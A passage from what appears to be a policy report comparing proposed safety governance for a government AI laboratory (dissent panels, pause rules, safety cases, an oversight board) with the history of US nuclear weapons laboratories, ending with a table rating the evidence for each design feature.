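| Foreign policy team | Staff follow rivals' progress and plan for crises | Had in part: the laboratories analysed foreign weapons, but diplomats and presidents made policy |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Had: Sandia and Los Alamos built satellite sensors to detect nuclear tests |
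| Limits on automated research | The board decides what AI researchers may do | Lacked: the laboratories have no close precedent |

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for dissent, in which a three-person panel reviews a technical objection. The critic could remain anonymous by having a representative speak for them. This might have helped the AEC's cooling experts, but only if Shaw had not controlled the panel or the experts' budgets. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". An AI researcher might have good reason to worry but be unable to prove such a danger, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

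The pause rules would let a junior engineer stop a training run through one designated colleague. Managers would have to justify a longer pause within hours, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project. But an hour's pause would disrupt far less work than the months-long shutdown of Los Alamos over supposedly missing disks that had never existed. The project would also need to agree in advance which results should stop work, because managers under pressure to finish will find reasons to continue.

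The board would be the largest change from the laboratories' practice. Before each major step, the staff would have to present a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the step is safe enough), and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses would be likely. A president who wanted to beat China might not tolerate them. The report therefore recommends that Congress write the board's powers into law, but a later Congress could repeal that law.

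### Where the comparison with the laboratories breaks down

Private companies already lead in AI, so a new government laboratory is unlikely to overtake them. Their lead matters less for safety work. Private companies built America's nuclear power stations, but the best evidence about the stations' emergency cooling came from tests at a government site in Idaho.

Materials are also easier to guard than information. Khanna (2026) writes in *Who should own AI?* that a government can fence in uranium, but that AI consists of code and knowledge that have already spread around the world. Weights are easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips. According to Belfield, each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A government could therefore watch the largest training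 runs, but it could not recall published weights. The laboratories' experience with stolen secrets is more relevant to AI than their experience with guarding plutonium.

AI models improve within months, but the laboratories planned years ahead, so several generations of models might come out before a new FFRDC opened. A public laboratory can move quickly, though. Los Alamos reorganised itself within weeks in 1944, when it had wartime money and a director with broad authority. DOE's normal budget and approval procedures are much slower.

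The weapons laboratories had one customer that could say what it wanted. A laboratory building general-purpose AI would have potential customers in every industry and government department, and would face pressure to serve them all. A testing laboratory that worked for a single agency would avoid this problem.

The hardest difference to judge is that AI may soon do much of the research. A laboratory with 50 employees would be easier to close than one with 10,000, because fewer jobs in a congressional district would depend on it. But it would have fewer people who could notice a problem and testify about it. In the cooling hearings, Philip Rittenhouse could name about 30 colleagues who shared his doubts. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would require more supervision as AI sped up the research. No national laboratory has worked this way, so the laboratories' history can't show whether the extra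 supervision would be enough.

### Which design features have evidence behind them?

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each feature. "Strong" means that several separate cases agree, "moderate" means that there are only a few cases or that they have other plausible explanations, and "weak" means that there is only one case or that the evidence is contradictory. The last column shows whether the feature matters more for testing and safety research or for building more capable models.

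| Design feature | What happened at the laboratories | Evidence | Matters more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers independent of the people promoting the technology | The AEC's reactor division controlled its critics' funding | Strong | Safety |
| Outside reviewers with a legal right of access | Congress restored the nuclear safety board's access after DOE restricted it | Moderate | Safety |
| Reviewers who can stop dangerous work | A licensing board made a utility redesign its Malibu reactor, while most other reviewers could only advise | Moderate | Both |
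| Protection for staff who object | Gofman and Tamplin lost funding, and Weinberg lost his job | Moderate | Safety |
| One official in charge of security | Divided responsibility caused trouble at Sandia, at Y-12 and in DOE's insider-threat programme | Strong | Capability |
| Strict compartments for secrets | They limited what technicians could take, but not what Fuchs could | Moderate | Capability |
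| Publication unless there is a specific reason for secrecy | Secrecy led to duplicated fusion research and hid experiments on patients | Strong | Safety |
| A specific task with a deadline | Yearly warhead assessments gave the weapons laboratories a clear purpose | Moderate | Safety |
| A fixed end date | The wartime Radiation Laboratory closed, but DOE's science laboratories never have | Weak | Capability |
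| Equipment bought in stages from several suppliers | Exascale computing survived Aurora's delays, while the Super Collider depended on one huge machine | Moderate | Capability |
| Regular review by outside experts | The Office of Science found construction problems early, but the NNSA's largest projects still went over budget | Moderate | Capability |
| A private or university operator | It allowed higher pay, but did not protect Weinberg from the AEC | Weak | Both |
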